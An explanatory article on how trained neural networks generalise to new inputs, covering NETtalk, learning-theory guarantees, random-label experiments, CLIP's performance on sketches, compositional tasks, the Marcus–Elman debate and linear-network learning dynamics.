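# How a trained neural network responds correctly to new inputs

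## What it means for a network to get a new input right

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Engineers give it examples with the correct answers, rather than rules for the task, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network until its answers match the correct ones. Networks of this kind now recognise photographs, transcribe speech and write text. Their usefulness depends on how they handle inputs that were not among the examples. A trained network often gets these right too, even when they look quite unlike the examples. Machine-learning researchers call this generalisation. Computer scientists and philosophers of mind have worked for decades on how it comes about and how far anyone can predict where it will hold, but they have settled neither question.

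### Units, weights and training

A small, old network can illustrate everything involved in getting a new input right. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network that turns letters into phonemes, the elementary speech sounds of a language. Irregular English spelling makes this difficult. For example, the "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have".

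NETtalk's units are arranged in three layers, with 203 input units that receive the text, 80 "hidden" units in the middle, and 26 output units that deliver the result. Each unit has an activation, a number close to 0 when the unit is inactive and close to 1 when it is highly active. Each connection between two units has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit raises or lowers the activation of the other. To compute its activation, a hidden or output unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection and adds up the products. If the total is E, the activation is 1/(1 + e^(−E)), so a total of −4 gives about 0.02, 0 gives 0.5, and 4 gives about 0.98. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* points out that since all units follow much the same simple rule, a network's abilities must depend mainly on its weights.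 NETtalk has 18,629 weights, counting an adjustable threshold for each unit.

The text moves through a window seven letters wide, and the network must give the phoneme for the middle letter. Each position has 29 input units, 26 for letters and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and exactly one of them is on at a time. The output units represent features of speech such as voicing and vowel height, with five more for stress and syllable boundaries. For the "c" in "a cat", the correct output is the pattern for /k/.

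The weights begin as random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3, so the first outputs are noise. A training sample is one item that the procedure uses to adjust the weights, in this case a window of seven letters with the correct phoneme for the middle one. The procedure runs the sample through the network and calculates the error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each output unit's activation and its correct value. It then works out whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the error, starting at the output layer and going back towards the input, and changes the weights slightly. This is backpropagation, the most widely used form of training by error correction. Early in training, NETtalk distinguished vowels from consonants but gave the same vowel for all vowels and the same consonant for all consonants, which sounded like babbling. After fifty passes through 1,024 words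 of a child's recorded speech, it got 95% of the phonemes in those words right.

Those 1,024 words were its training set, the collection of all its training samples. A good score on the training set shows little by itself, since a network could in principle reach it by storing each answer separately. Researchers therefore keep a test set of other items with known answers, which they don't use to adjust the weights. Sejnowski and Rosenberg tested the network on the next 439 words from the same speaker, and it got 78% of the phonemes right. They also trained a version with 120 hidden units on the 1,000 most common English words. It scored 98% on those words and, without further training, 77% on a whole dictionary of 20,012 words, about one in twenty of which were training words. They estimated that the weights of the 80-unit network hold about 80,000 bits of information, too few to store the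 dictionary and its pronunciations as a list, which would take nearly 2,000,000 bits.

### Encodings and the things they encode

An input encoding is the set of numbers that the input layer receives for an item. For NETtalk it is a string of 203 zeros and ones, seven of which are ones. For an image classifier it is a list of pixel values, and for a language model it is a series of codes for pieces of text. A distal property is a property of the item itself, such as a letter in an English word standing for a vowel or the animal in a photograph being a dog.

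Two items can share a distal property even when their encodings have nothing in common. For example, the "a" in "brave" and the second "e" in "telephone" both stand for vowels. When the "a" is in the middle of the window, the seven positions hold a word boundary, b, r, a, v, e and another word boundary. When the "e" is in the middle, they hold t, e, l, e, p, h and o. No position holds the same character in both cases, so the encodings share no active units. An input whose encoding is unlike those of the training samples is perceptually different from them, even if it shares distal properties with them.

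A pattern of activation across a layer can also be described as a point in a space with one axis for each unit. This space is called the layer's state space, and for NETtalk's hidden layer it has 80 dimensions. Distances in it work as they do in two dimensions, so one can measure whether two inputs produce nearby points. After training, the points often lie in clusters.

One can describe NETtalk as a function from lists of 203 numbers to lists of 26 numbers, or as a function from letters in English words to the sounds that speakers make for them. The second description gives its embedded function, which is its input-output function in terms of things in its environment. The term comes from Shea's (2003) doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*. An embedded function is not enough to make a system represent anything; Shea notes that one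 could specify a carburettor by its function too. But a list of 26 numbers is neither right nor wrong until someone relates it to the way people pronounce a word such as "cat", so without an embedded function there is no correct answer.

### Projection in the narrow sense

Shea wants to explain a systematic relation between the samples a network trained on and the wider set of inputs it handles correctly. He uses "projects" only for performance that shows this relation, though the word could naturally describe any performance that is correct over a wide range of cases.

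High accuracy alone does not show that a system can work out new cases from old ones. DECtalk, a commercial speech system of the 1980s, relied on a look-up table of about a million bits for common and irregular words. It could pronounce a word in that table because somebody had entered the pronunciation. However long the table, it provides no way to derive the pronunciation of one word from those of others. NETtalk's 77% accuracy on the dictionary may be modest, but the network had trained on 1,000 words and gave mostly correct phonemes for thousands of words outside that set. As Shea concedes, this could logically be luck, but that is hardly plausible over so many words.

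Shea proposes that the new items share distal properties with the training samples, and that explaining correct responses this way requires ascribing content to the network's internal states, meaning that they represent something about the item presented. He also admits that his definition presupposes a task for which someone can already say which outputs are correct.

### Why the list of weights does not explain success

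Shea accepts that anyone who has a network's architecture, weights and activation function can compute its output for any input. One could object that this leaves nothing to explain, but he considers such a description too specific to the one network. Networks of the same design that train on the same samples usually end up with quite different weights, because they start from different random values and process the samples in a different order. If all of them succeed, the reason ought to be something they share, which comparing their weights does not reveal.

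Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained three NETtalk networks from different random starting points and found completely different patterns of weights. But when they grouped the hidden layer's activation patterns by similarity, the same hierarchy appeared in all three, differing only in its details, with vowels entirely separate from consonants. Performance also hardly suffered when they changed every weight in a single network by a random amount of up to 0.5 in either direction, although the weights had an average size of only 0.8.

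For any single input, the calculation from the weights explains why the network produced /k/, but not why /k/ was correct, because English words and their sounds are not part of the calculation.

### Guarantees for inputs from the same source

Statisticians ask when a low error on the training set indicates a low error on new items. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the standard answer, statistical learning theory, for philosophical readers. The theory assumes that a source produces labelled items at random, according to fixed but unknown probabilities. The true risk of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels an item from that source. Its empirical error is the share of the training samples that it mislabels.

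The central theorem bounds the gap between these two quantities for the whole class of functions from which a training procedure selects. Suppose the class has finite capacity, meaning roughly that its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels is limited. Then for any margin ε and failure probability δ, there is a training set size large enough that, whatever the source, the gap is at most ε for every function in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

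The theorem's guarantee applies only if the training samples and new items are drawn independently from the same probabilities, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. NETtalk's dictionary test violates this assumption. The 1,000 most common words are not a random selection from the dictionary. They are among the most irregular in English, so the remaining words contain a different mixture of cases, and the guarantee does not apply to the 77%. Even when the assumption is met, the theorem limits only the average error rate. It does not show which inputs the network will get right, or what they have in common with the training samples.

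### Networks that fit random labels

Capacity proved to be a separate problem. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. It has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They then replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained again without changing the networks or settings. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. The results below are for two versions of Inception, a design for image recognition.

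| Images and network | Labels | Correct on training set | Correct on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small Inception | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR10, small Inception | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. The networks had therefore fitted labels unrelated to the images, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On CIFAR10 they also fitted images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the entire training set, but the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

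A network that can fit random labels can fit its training samples one by one, without learning anything that carries over to new photographs. The ability to fit the training set therefore cannot explain why the same network recognises new photographs after training on true labels. Limited capacity cannot explain it either. If the network could represent few enough functions for the theorem to apply, it should have made many training errors on the random labels. Nor can the usual techniques for restraining capacity, such as a penalty on large weights, explain it, since the networks generalised well without them and could in most cases fit random labels with them. NETtalk was too small relative to its dictionary to raise this puzzle, but the small Inception network has about 1.65 million weights for 50,000 images. Its two runs on CIFAR10 differed only in whether the labels were related to what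 the photographs showed.

Theorists still disagree about how much remains unexplained. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that long-standing frameworks such as PAC-Bayes, which does not penalise the size of the class of functions, already give informative guarantees for networks that fit their training data perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that many newer explanations appeal to a preference for simple functions during training, but they know of no theorem linking an individual function's simplicity to success on new inputs. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) considers no single classical framework able to explain the success of deep learning. This debate concerns new inputs from the same source as the training data, so even an agreed solution would not explain how networks generalise to inputs from elsewhere.

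Explaining projection requires knowing what structure the network forms from the training samples and what happens to a new input as it passes through that structure. A further question is whether someone who knows the samples and the task can predict which inputs the network will get right.

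## How different from the training samples new inputs can be

New inputs can be sorted into four grades by how much they differ from the training samples, and a network that handles one grade may fail on another. The mildest is a new draw from the source of the training samples, such as another photograph of a dog from the same collection. A changed appearance is a larger step, such as a pencil sketch of a dog given to a network trained on photographs of dogs. A new combination combines familiar parts in a way that no training sample did, such as a purple dog after training on brown dogs and purple cars. The most extreme inputs activate units that were never active in training. This would have happened in NETtalk if the letter "q" had never appeared in the leftmost position of its window during training and then appeared there in the test.

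Inputs that are more than new draws from the training distribution usually involve a distribution shift, meaning that they come from a different source than the training samples. The guarantees of statistical learning theory then no longer apply. How new an input is depends on the training set as much as on the input. A sketch of a dog has a new appearance for a network trained only on photographs, but not for one trained on thousands of sketches. Researchers therefore have to know what a network was trained on to judge how new an input is, and they often don't know this when the data comes from the web.

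### New draws from the same source

Most test sets in machine learning consist of new draws from the same source as the training samples. For example, the CIFAR10 test images that Zhang and colleagues used belong to the same collection as their training images.

A few new inputs are nearly identical to training samples. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) reports that 2.67% of the images in ImageNet's validation set have a near duplicate in its training set, meaning a copy that differs by no more than a small shift or crop. For ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes, the figure is 0.04%.

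### Sketches after photographs

Networks trained only on ImageNet's photographs do poorly on these sketches. A network that gets 68% of the validation photographs right should get only about 14% of the sketches right, based on the usual relation between the two scores.

CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI introduced in 2021 and trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, does far better. It turns images and texts into lists of numbers, and its training brings the list for each image close to the list for its caption. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its list with those for phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest. A version trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, gets 49% of the sketches right. A collection that large could easily contain sketches much like the ones in the test, so this result may not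 show that CLIP can handle a changed appearance.

To find out how much such images matter, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed them and trained CLIP again from scratch. They started from a version of LAION without duplicates, about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training photographs. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between the vectors (lists of numbers) that another CLIP network computes for them, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. The remaining training set was no more similar to any test sketch than ImageNet is.

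The procedure deleted 8.3 million images, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Close matches in the training set therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's lead over the expected 14%. However, CLIP was more accurate on sketches that had closer matches. It got about 35% right when even the closest LAION image was quite dissimilar, and up to 69% when LAION contained a duplicate. Some of that difference may arise because widely copied sketches are also easier to recognise.

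However, the experiment doesn't show that the retrained network could respond correctly to a style absent from its training samples. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats, cars and other things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and said that removing a whole style would require a classifier that could recognise it.

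A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built one, which they described in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They divided images into natural ones, which are mostly photographs, and renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They distinguished the two by texture, which natural images preserve in fine detail and renditions simplify or flatten. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers on 13,000 of them and applied the classifiers to the whole collection. They also checked a training set from the earlier project, from which the closest matches to six test sets had been removed. At least 6.4% of its images, or around 11 million, were renditions.

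They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone, and on sets of the same size that included renditions. The standard test sets also mixed the two kinds of image, so they cleaned those too. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training set (57 million images) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
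| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

All four networks do about equally well on natural images, but the network trained without renditions has less than half the accuracy of the others on renditions. The relative gap was about as large with 4 million training images as with 57 million, which gives little reason to expect that more photographs would close it.

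Most of CLIP's accuracy on drawings therefore depended on drawings in its training set, so their appearance was not new to it. Still, 17.8% is much better than guessing, so some of what the network learned from photographs does carry over to drawings. The figure may be a little too high, because the classifier made mistakes. In a separate check on labelled images, only 95% of the images it marked as natural were natural. CLIP also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings when its training set contained more natural images.

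### New combinations of familiar parts

The results of the two experiments are consistent if CLIP can recognise a sketch of a dog after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of other things, which would be success on a new combination of object and style. Neither experiment tested this directly, and testing it with LAION would be hard because nobody has a complete record of which objects appear in which styles in that dataset. Researchers who generate their own training data can control which combinations it includes.

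Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, did this with artificial tasks. Each task is a function that turns one list of numbers, x, into another, and it combines up to three of 16 modules. A module is a fixed matrix Θ. The task multiplies each of its modules by a strength z between 0.5 and 1 and adds them up. With three modules the function is

output = Ω · ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + z₃Θ₃) x)

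where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and Ω is a matrix that all tasks share. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16. The network under test receives x and a description of the task, and it has to produce the correct output. Redhardt and colleagues held some tasks back from training and used them as the test.

They used a network of fully connected layers, with no special mechanism for combining parts. They measured its success by R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the network's outputs account for, where 1 is perfect. On the unseen tasks it scored between 0.95 and 1.00, depending on the form of the description. It scored 1.00 when the description listed the strengths of the modules directly or put them into words, and 0.97 when the description consisted only of a few inputs with their correct outputs.

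Larger networks did better on unseen combinations when trained on enough tasks, even though they have more room to store each training task separately. Redhardt and colleagues proved that an ordinary network can approximate every combination with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas storing the combinations one by one would take exponentially many units. They proved only that such a network exists and left open under what conditions training is sure to find it.

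Success also depended on which combinations the training set contained. If a module never appears in training, the network can't learn it and generally fails on tasks that include it. The network also does worse if the modules in one group appear only with each other, or if some modules are very rare. Redhardt and colleagues conclude that more data and larger networks lead to success on new combinations only if the training tasks cover the range of possible tasks well enough.

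*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025), published in the same month, might seem to reach the opposite conclusion about scale, because adding images did not always help. The researchers trained image networks to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape. Four colours and four shapes make 16 combinations. If each colour and each shape appears in only two of them during training, the network trains on eight and is tested on the other eight. The researchers could produce many images of each training combination by varying things like position and rotation, but more images of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on the missing ones. Accuracy did improve with more colours and shapes, and with more combinations of them. The test was also generous, because the researchers chose the version of each network that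 scored best on the test combinations.

The disagreement is mostly about what "scaling" means. Redhardt and colleagues scale up the data by adding tasks, each of which is another combination. Both groups therefore credit the variety of combinations in the training set. A larger dataset collected from the web won't necessarily provide that variety. Uselis and colleagues found that plausible adjective-noun pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent in LAION-400M.

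### Units that were never active in training

In all these experiments, training had adjusted the weights that the new inputs relied on. In 1998 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman disagreed about what to conclude when training has not adjusted those weights.

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) argued that people can extend a relationship to any item, but that the networks then popular as models of the mind could not learn to do this outside their "training space", roughly the range of feature values in their training samples. For example, people given the pairs 2 and 2, 4 and 4, 6 and 6, and 8 and 8 expect 7 to go with 7, although the pairs fit equally well with a rule that copies even numbers and subtracts one from odd numbers, which would pair 7 with 6. Marcus took the networks' limitation as a reason to believe that the mind manipulates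 symbols, with variables that can stand for any item.

In his test case, a network has to copy a binary number from its input to its output. It trains only on even numbers, which all end in 0, and is then tested on odd numbers. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, ran a five-digit version, training on the 16 even numbers from 0 to 30 and testing on the 16 odd numbers from 1 to 31. Their simplest network has five input units, each connected to all five output units, and no hidden layer.

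The failure follows from the way in which backpropagation changes weights. Call the inputs x₁ to x₅, and let wᵢⱼ be the weight from input j to output i. Leaving thresholds aside, output unit i receives the total

Eᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + wᵢ₃x₃ + wᵢ₄x₄ + wᵢ₅x₅

and each sample changes the weight wᵢⱼ by

−η · δᵢ · xⱼ

where η is a small step size and δᵢ measures how the error of output i changes with its total. The change is proportional to the input xⱼ. In every even number x₅ is 0, so the five weights that lead from the last input keep their random starting values throughout training.

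Suppose the trained network copies 01010 correctly and then receives 01011. Each output unit gets the same total as before plus one untrained weight. The correct value for the last output was 0 in all 16 training samples, so training has adjusted its other weights to keep it off. It will come on only if its untrained weight happens to be large enough. Otherwise the network gives the wrong answer, 01010. The first four outputs copy their inputs, but each output unit has its own weights, and its errors change only those weights. Nothing learned in the first four positions therefore carries over to the fifth, which Marcus called training independence.

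Mitchell and Bowers' network copied 100% of the even numbers correctly and 12% of the odd ones, averaged over 100 runs with different starting weights. Its usual mistake is not unreasonable given the data. Marcus (2003) points out in *Relations between Variables* that when the input is 1111 in a four-digit version, the answer 1110 is as consistent with the training samples as 1111 is, though hardly any person would give it.

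Elman accepted that networks fail in this way but denied that it was a defect. His 1998 conference paper, *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, compared the failure to limits on perception in animals and people. Cats that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop the neurons that respond to them. Japanese speakers have difficulty telling "r" from "l", a contrast their language doesn't use. People may seem to generalise to new features in an experiment, but they have a lifetime of experience with those features, whereas a network usually has only its training set.

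He thought the more important question was whether a network can use a familiar word in a new role. He trained a network to predict the next word in simple sentences, with a separate input unit for each word. In one set of 1,000 sentences, "boy" appeared as a subject but never as a direct object. After 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, the network predicted "boy" only weakly after "the girl talks to", although it predicted other words for people there. After 10,000 steps it predicted "boy" as well. The word had occurred in many of the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", and the network's internal activations for all four words had become similar. With much more training on the same sentences, the prediction faded because "boy" never appeared as an object.

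This answers critics who claimed that networks could not put a word to a new use, but it doesn't answer Marcus's case. The unit for "boy" was active throughout training, so a sentence with "boy" as its object is a new combination. Elman distinguished the two cases.

The comparison with cats is also weaker than it looks. People copy the last digit correctly because a 1 looks the same in every column, so it isn't a new feature to them. The network's encoding gives each position its own unit, and nothing connects a 1 in the fifth position with a 1 in the fourth. Mitchell and Bowers expect that people would also find an unseen symbol much harder if the task were disguised so that each position had its own arbitrary symbols and the output used a different order, with "!h*7@" having to become "8j?:y".

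A different encoding can remove the problem. If a single input unit carries the whole number as its activation and the connection to a single output unit has a weight of 1, the network copies 7 as easily as 8. Marcus describes such networks in his 2003 chapter. They generalise freely because, with a simple linear output, they can compute only functions of the form f(x) = mx + b.

Mitchell and Bowers kept the five separate units and changed the connections. In a convolutional network, a type that engineers developed for images, every position uses the same set of weights. The total for output i becomes

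Eᵢ = … + v₋₁xᵢ₋₁ + v₀xᵢ + v₁xᵢ₊₁ + …

with the same v₋₁, v₀ and v₁ for every i. Training on the first four digits increases v₀, the weight from each input to the output in the same position, and the fifth position uses that weight too. This network copied all the odd numbers correctly, although no training sample had ever turned on the last input. It can compute fewer functions than the fully connected network, and the rule that copies only even numbers is among those it cannot compute.

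Marcus was therefore right about networks with independent weights, but his result does not extend to every neural network. Convolutional networks, which share weights across positions, had existed since 1980. He could reply that the shared weights amount to a built-in rule. The designers had to know in advance that all positions should be treated alike, and they could not have learned this from the training samples. His 2003 chapter explains that a computer copies a variable by performing the same operation on each of its bits, which is very close to what the convolutional network does. He had also allowed from the start that a network that implements operations on symbols might escape the problem.

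Other networks had trouble with a related task. Marcus and colleagues reported in 1999 that seven-month-old infants who had listened to sequences such as "ga ti ga" could distinguish that pattern from "ga ti ti" in syllables they had not heard in the experiment. In *Classicism vs. Eliminative Connectionism* (2005), Vilcu retested several networks proposed as models of this ability. A few learned some simple patterns, but all had serious problems with new input. Mitchell and Bowers also solved this task by sharing weights, this time across words.

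### Tasks built to be new

The ARC-AGI tests are designed to present novel problems. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that the best score by a leading model at the time of release was 0.50%. The foundation later reported scores of 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

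On the day it reported 62.7%, the foundation also reported 99.9% for the same model. The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that passes information between the environment and the model. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage the information available to the model during a long task. Because both runs used the same model, a difference in training samples can't explain the 37-point gap. Each score measures the network together with its harness, so neither isolates how well the network itself handles new inputs.

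It is also hard to say which grade of novelty these environments represent. A developer can keep exact copies of a test out of the training set and still train on many similar tasks, just as CLIP's pruned training set still contained millions of drawings. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months could reflect a better ability to handle unfamiliar situations, more training on environments of this kind, or both. Researchers could separate such explanations for CLIP because LAION is public and they could afford to retrain the network. When the developer of a leading commercial model keeps its training data private, outsiders can't examine the data or retrain the model.

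Even when training data are public, it can be unclear whether they contain a given style or type of task, because the boundaries of these categories are vague. In 2023 Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked whether a tattoo, or a small drawing on an object in a photograph, counts as a sketch. They later estimated that renditions made up 7.9% of LAION using a strict classifier and 13.9% using a more lenient one. The strict classifier left 64% of the images in an ambiguous category.

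## How the training samples shape the network's internal structure

Backpropagation adjusts weights to reduce an error, without specifying which items the hidden layer should group together. NETtalk's hidden layer still came to separate vowels from consonants. Such groupings must come from regularities in the training samples and from how the network learns them. For very simple networks, theorists can calculate which groupings form and in what order.

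### Broad distinctions before fine ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses deep linear networks. These have a hidden layer, but each unit passes on its total unchanged instead of squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and must output the item's properties. For an input x, the hidden activations are h = W₁x and the outputs are ŷ = W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights.

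Suppose that there are four items, each with its own input unit, and seven properties:

| | grows | moves | has roots | flies | swims | has bark | has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the correlations between items and properties into modes. Each mode has a strength, s, and links a pattern across the items to the properties that go with it. Here, one mode covers what all four items have in common, another contrasts the animals with the plants, and two more contrast the canary with the salmon and the oak with the rose. Their strengths are proportional to √7, √3, 1 and 1, or about 2.6, 1.7, 1 and 1. The contrast between animals and plants is stronger than the one between canary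 and salmon because it involves all four items and six of the properties, rather than two of each.

To calculate how the network learns these modes, Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that each training step is small, and that the weights start out small. If the starting weights are also balanced between the two layers, the network learns each mode independently of the others. For a single mode it then behaves like a chain of two weights, w₁ into the hidden layer and w₂ out of it. Their product, a = w₁w₂, measures how much of the mode the network has learned, and training is complete when a equals s. Backpropagation changes the two weights at the rates

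τ · dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a) and τ · dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)

where t counts passes through the training set and τ is a constant that is larger when the training steps are smaller. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and it follows that

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Starting from a small value a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

While a is small, it grows at a rate proportional to itself, because each weight can change only as fast as the other weight lets the error through. The mode therefore stays near zero for a while, rises steeply and levels off at s. It reaches half its final strength at

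t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.01, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at 0.75τ, when a mode of strength 1 has reached only 4% of its final strength. The weaker mode is half learned at 2.30τ. So the network learns the broad distinctions first, because they account for more of the training data.

This sequence depends on the hidden layer. Without one, each mode has a single weight instead of a chain of two, and its strength follows s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) plus a small remainder from its starting value. The mode reaches half strength at about 0.7τ whether s is 4 or 1, so the network learns all the distinctions at about the same time.

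The sequence also produces mistakes that no training sample supports. Suppose the network has learned the two broadest modes of the table but not yet the contrast between canary and salmon. It then gives both animals the average of their properties, so it outputs 0.5 for "flies" when given the salmon. That output was near 0 at the start of training and returns to 0 once the network has learned the finer contrast. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's false beliefs, for example that worms have bones. They proved that a network without a hidden layer never makes these errors.

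The exact solution holds only for linear networks, but nonlinear ones can follow the same course. Saxe and colleagues reproduce an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network that first distinguished animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual species. NETtalk's babbling stage looks similar, although nobody has derived it from the formula.

### Categories too weak to learn

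Not every regularity in a training set is strong enough for the network to find. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of K_o items that tend to share K_f features, hidden in a larger set of N_o items and N_f features. Each of the category's features occurs in its members with probability p, while any other combination of item and feature occurs with a lower probability q. Whether the network finds the category depends on a single number, its coherence:

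C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] · K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

If C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. Above 1, it learns the category better as C increases. For example, if the first factor is 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features in a set of 1,000 items and 1,600 features has a coherence of about 1.26, just enough for the network to begin learning it. With 30 items and 30 features, the coherence would be about 0.71, and the network would not learn the category. This result comes from a simple model with separate categories and random noise, so the threshold can't be applied directly to photographs. But it shows that a network can fail to learn a real category that is present in its training samples.

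Even when the training samples determine every answer a network gives, its internal structure also depends on its starting weights. Saxe and colleagues found that two linear networks that started from small random weights ended up with nearly the same similarities between items in their hidden layers, even though the individual units behaved differently. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had seen the same pattern in their three versions of NETtalk. Saxe and colleagues also found that networks that started from large random weights learned to give the same outputs, but the similarities in their hidden layers differed.

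### How a new fact spreads to other items

Psychologists use "inductive projection" for the way people extend a new fact to other things. A child who learns that canaries are warm-blooded may conclude that robins are too. Saxe and colleagues modelled this by adding an output unit for the new property and adjusting only the weights that lead to it from the hidden layer. If the network learns that item i has the property, its output for another item j is

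ŷ = (h_j · h_i) / ‖h_i‖²

where h_i and h_j are the hidden activations for the two items. The output is 1 for item i itself, and for other items it depends on how similar their hidden activations are to those of i.

Suppose the network learns something new about the canary at different stages of training. The table shows what the formula gives for the other items in the example at each stage.

| Modes learned so far | salmon | oak and rose |
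|---|---|---|
| what all four share | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| also animals against plants | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| all four modes | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Early in training, the network generalizes the new fact to everything, and later mainly to other animals. Children's inferences narrow in a similar way as they grow older.

In inductive projection, unlike projection in Shea's sense, the network trains on the new fact before it answers. It also needs this training when the item is new, because training has never changed the weights from that item's input unit, as in Marcus's copying task, so the network can't give the item's properties at first. If it then learns one fact, such as that a "blick" can move, it also attributes to the blick other properties whose internal representations resemble that of moving. A network needs no such extra training to respond correctly to a new photograph, because the photograph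 activates input units that training has already used. The principle that carries over from the linear case is that items with similar hidden activations receive similar answers.

A linear network is too limited for many tasks, because each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose one input unit stands for the canary and another for the question "what can it do?". In a linear network, the question unit would add the same amount to the output for "flies" whether the item was a canary or an oak. Nonlinear units let the effect of one input depend on another.

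### What the network has to predict

The psychologist David Rumelhart designed a nonlinear network that *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2007) describes and uses, in variant forms, as a model of human knowledge. It has one input unit for each of eight plants and animals and one for each relation, such as "can" or "is". When the canary and "can" units are on, the correct outputs are "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The input encodings of any two species are equally different, so a robin's encoding is no closer to a canary's than to a rose's. Each species activates a layer of representation units, whose weights change during training. By the end of training, similar species produce similar patterns in this layer.

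The similarity between robins and canaries can only have come from the outputs the network was trained to produce. The two birds require many of the same outputs, so training changes their weights in similar ways. If the network had to give only the sex of individual animals, training would instead group a rooster with a bull, because the contrast between animals and plants would no longer help to predict the output.

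Rumelhart built on Geoffrey Hinton's family-tree network of 1986, which learned facts about an English and an Italian family with trees of the same shape. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "mother", and had to name the relative. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the inputs contained no information about nationality or generation. After training, one hidden unit responded mainly to nationality and another to generation. Both properties help with the task, because everyone in a tree has the same nationality, and "mother" always leads one generation up. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts and tested it on the other four, most of which it got right. Four questions are too few to measure its accuracy, but random guessing among 24 people would rarely do as well.

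Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, without lists of properties or relatives, so their structure has to come from how words occur together. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, worked out what this implies for categories such as bird, animal and organism. They took these categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, and found that words closer together in the hierarchy appear near each other in text more often. In their taxonomy of organisms, a fitted curve for this tendency falls to about 29% of its previous value with each further step between two words in the hierarchy.

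They then considered word2vec, a method that gives each word a vector based on the words around it. If two words' tendency to occur together is always positive and decreases steadily with their distance in the hierarchy, one can derive the main directions along which the vectors differ. The largest barely distinguishes the branches. The next separates the broadest branches, such as animals and plants, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. These directions are ordered by size, whereas the order in Saxe and colleagues' result is by time during training, but in both cases the broad distinctions dominate because their statistics are stronger.

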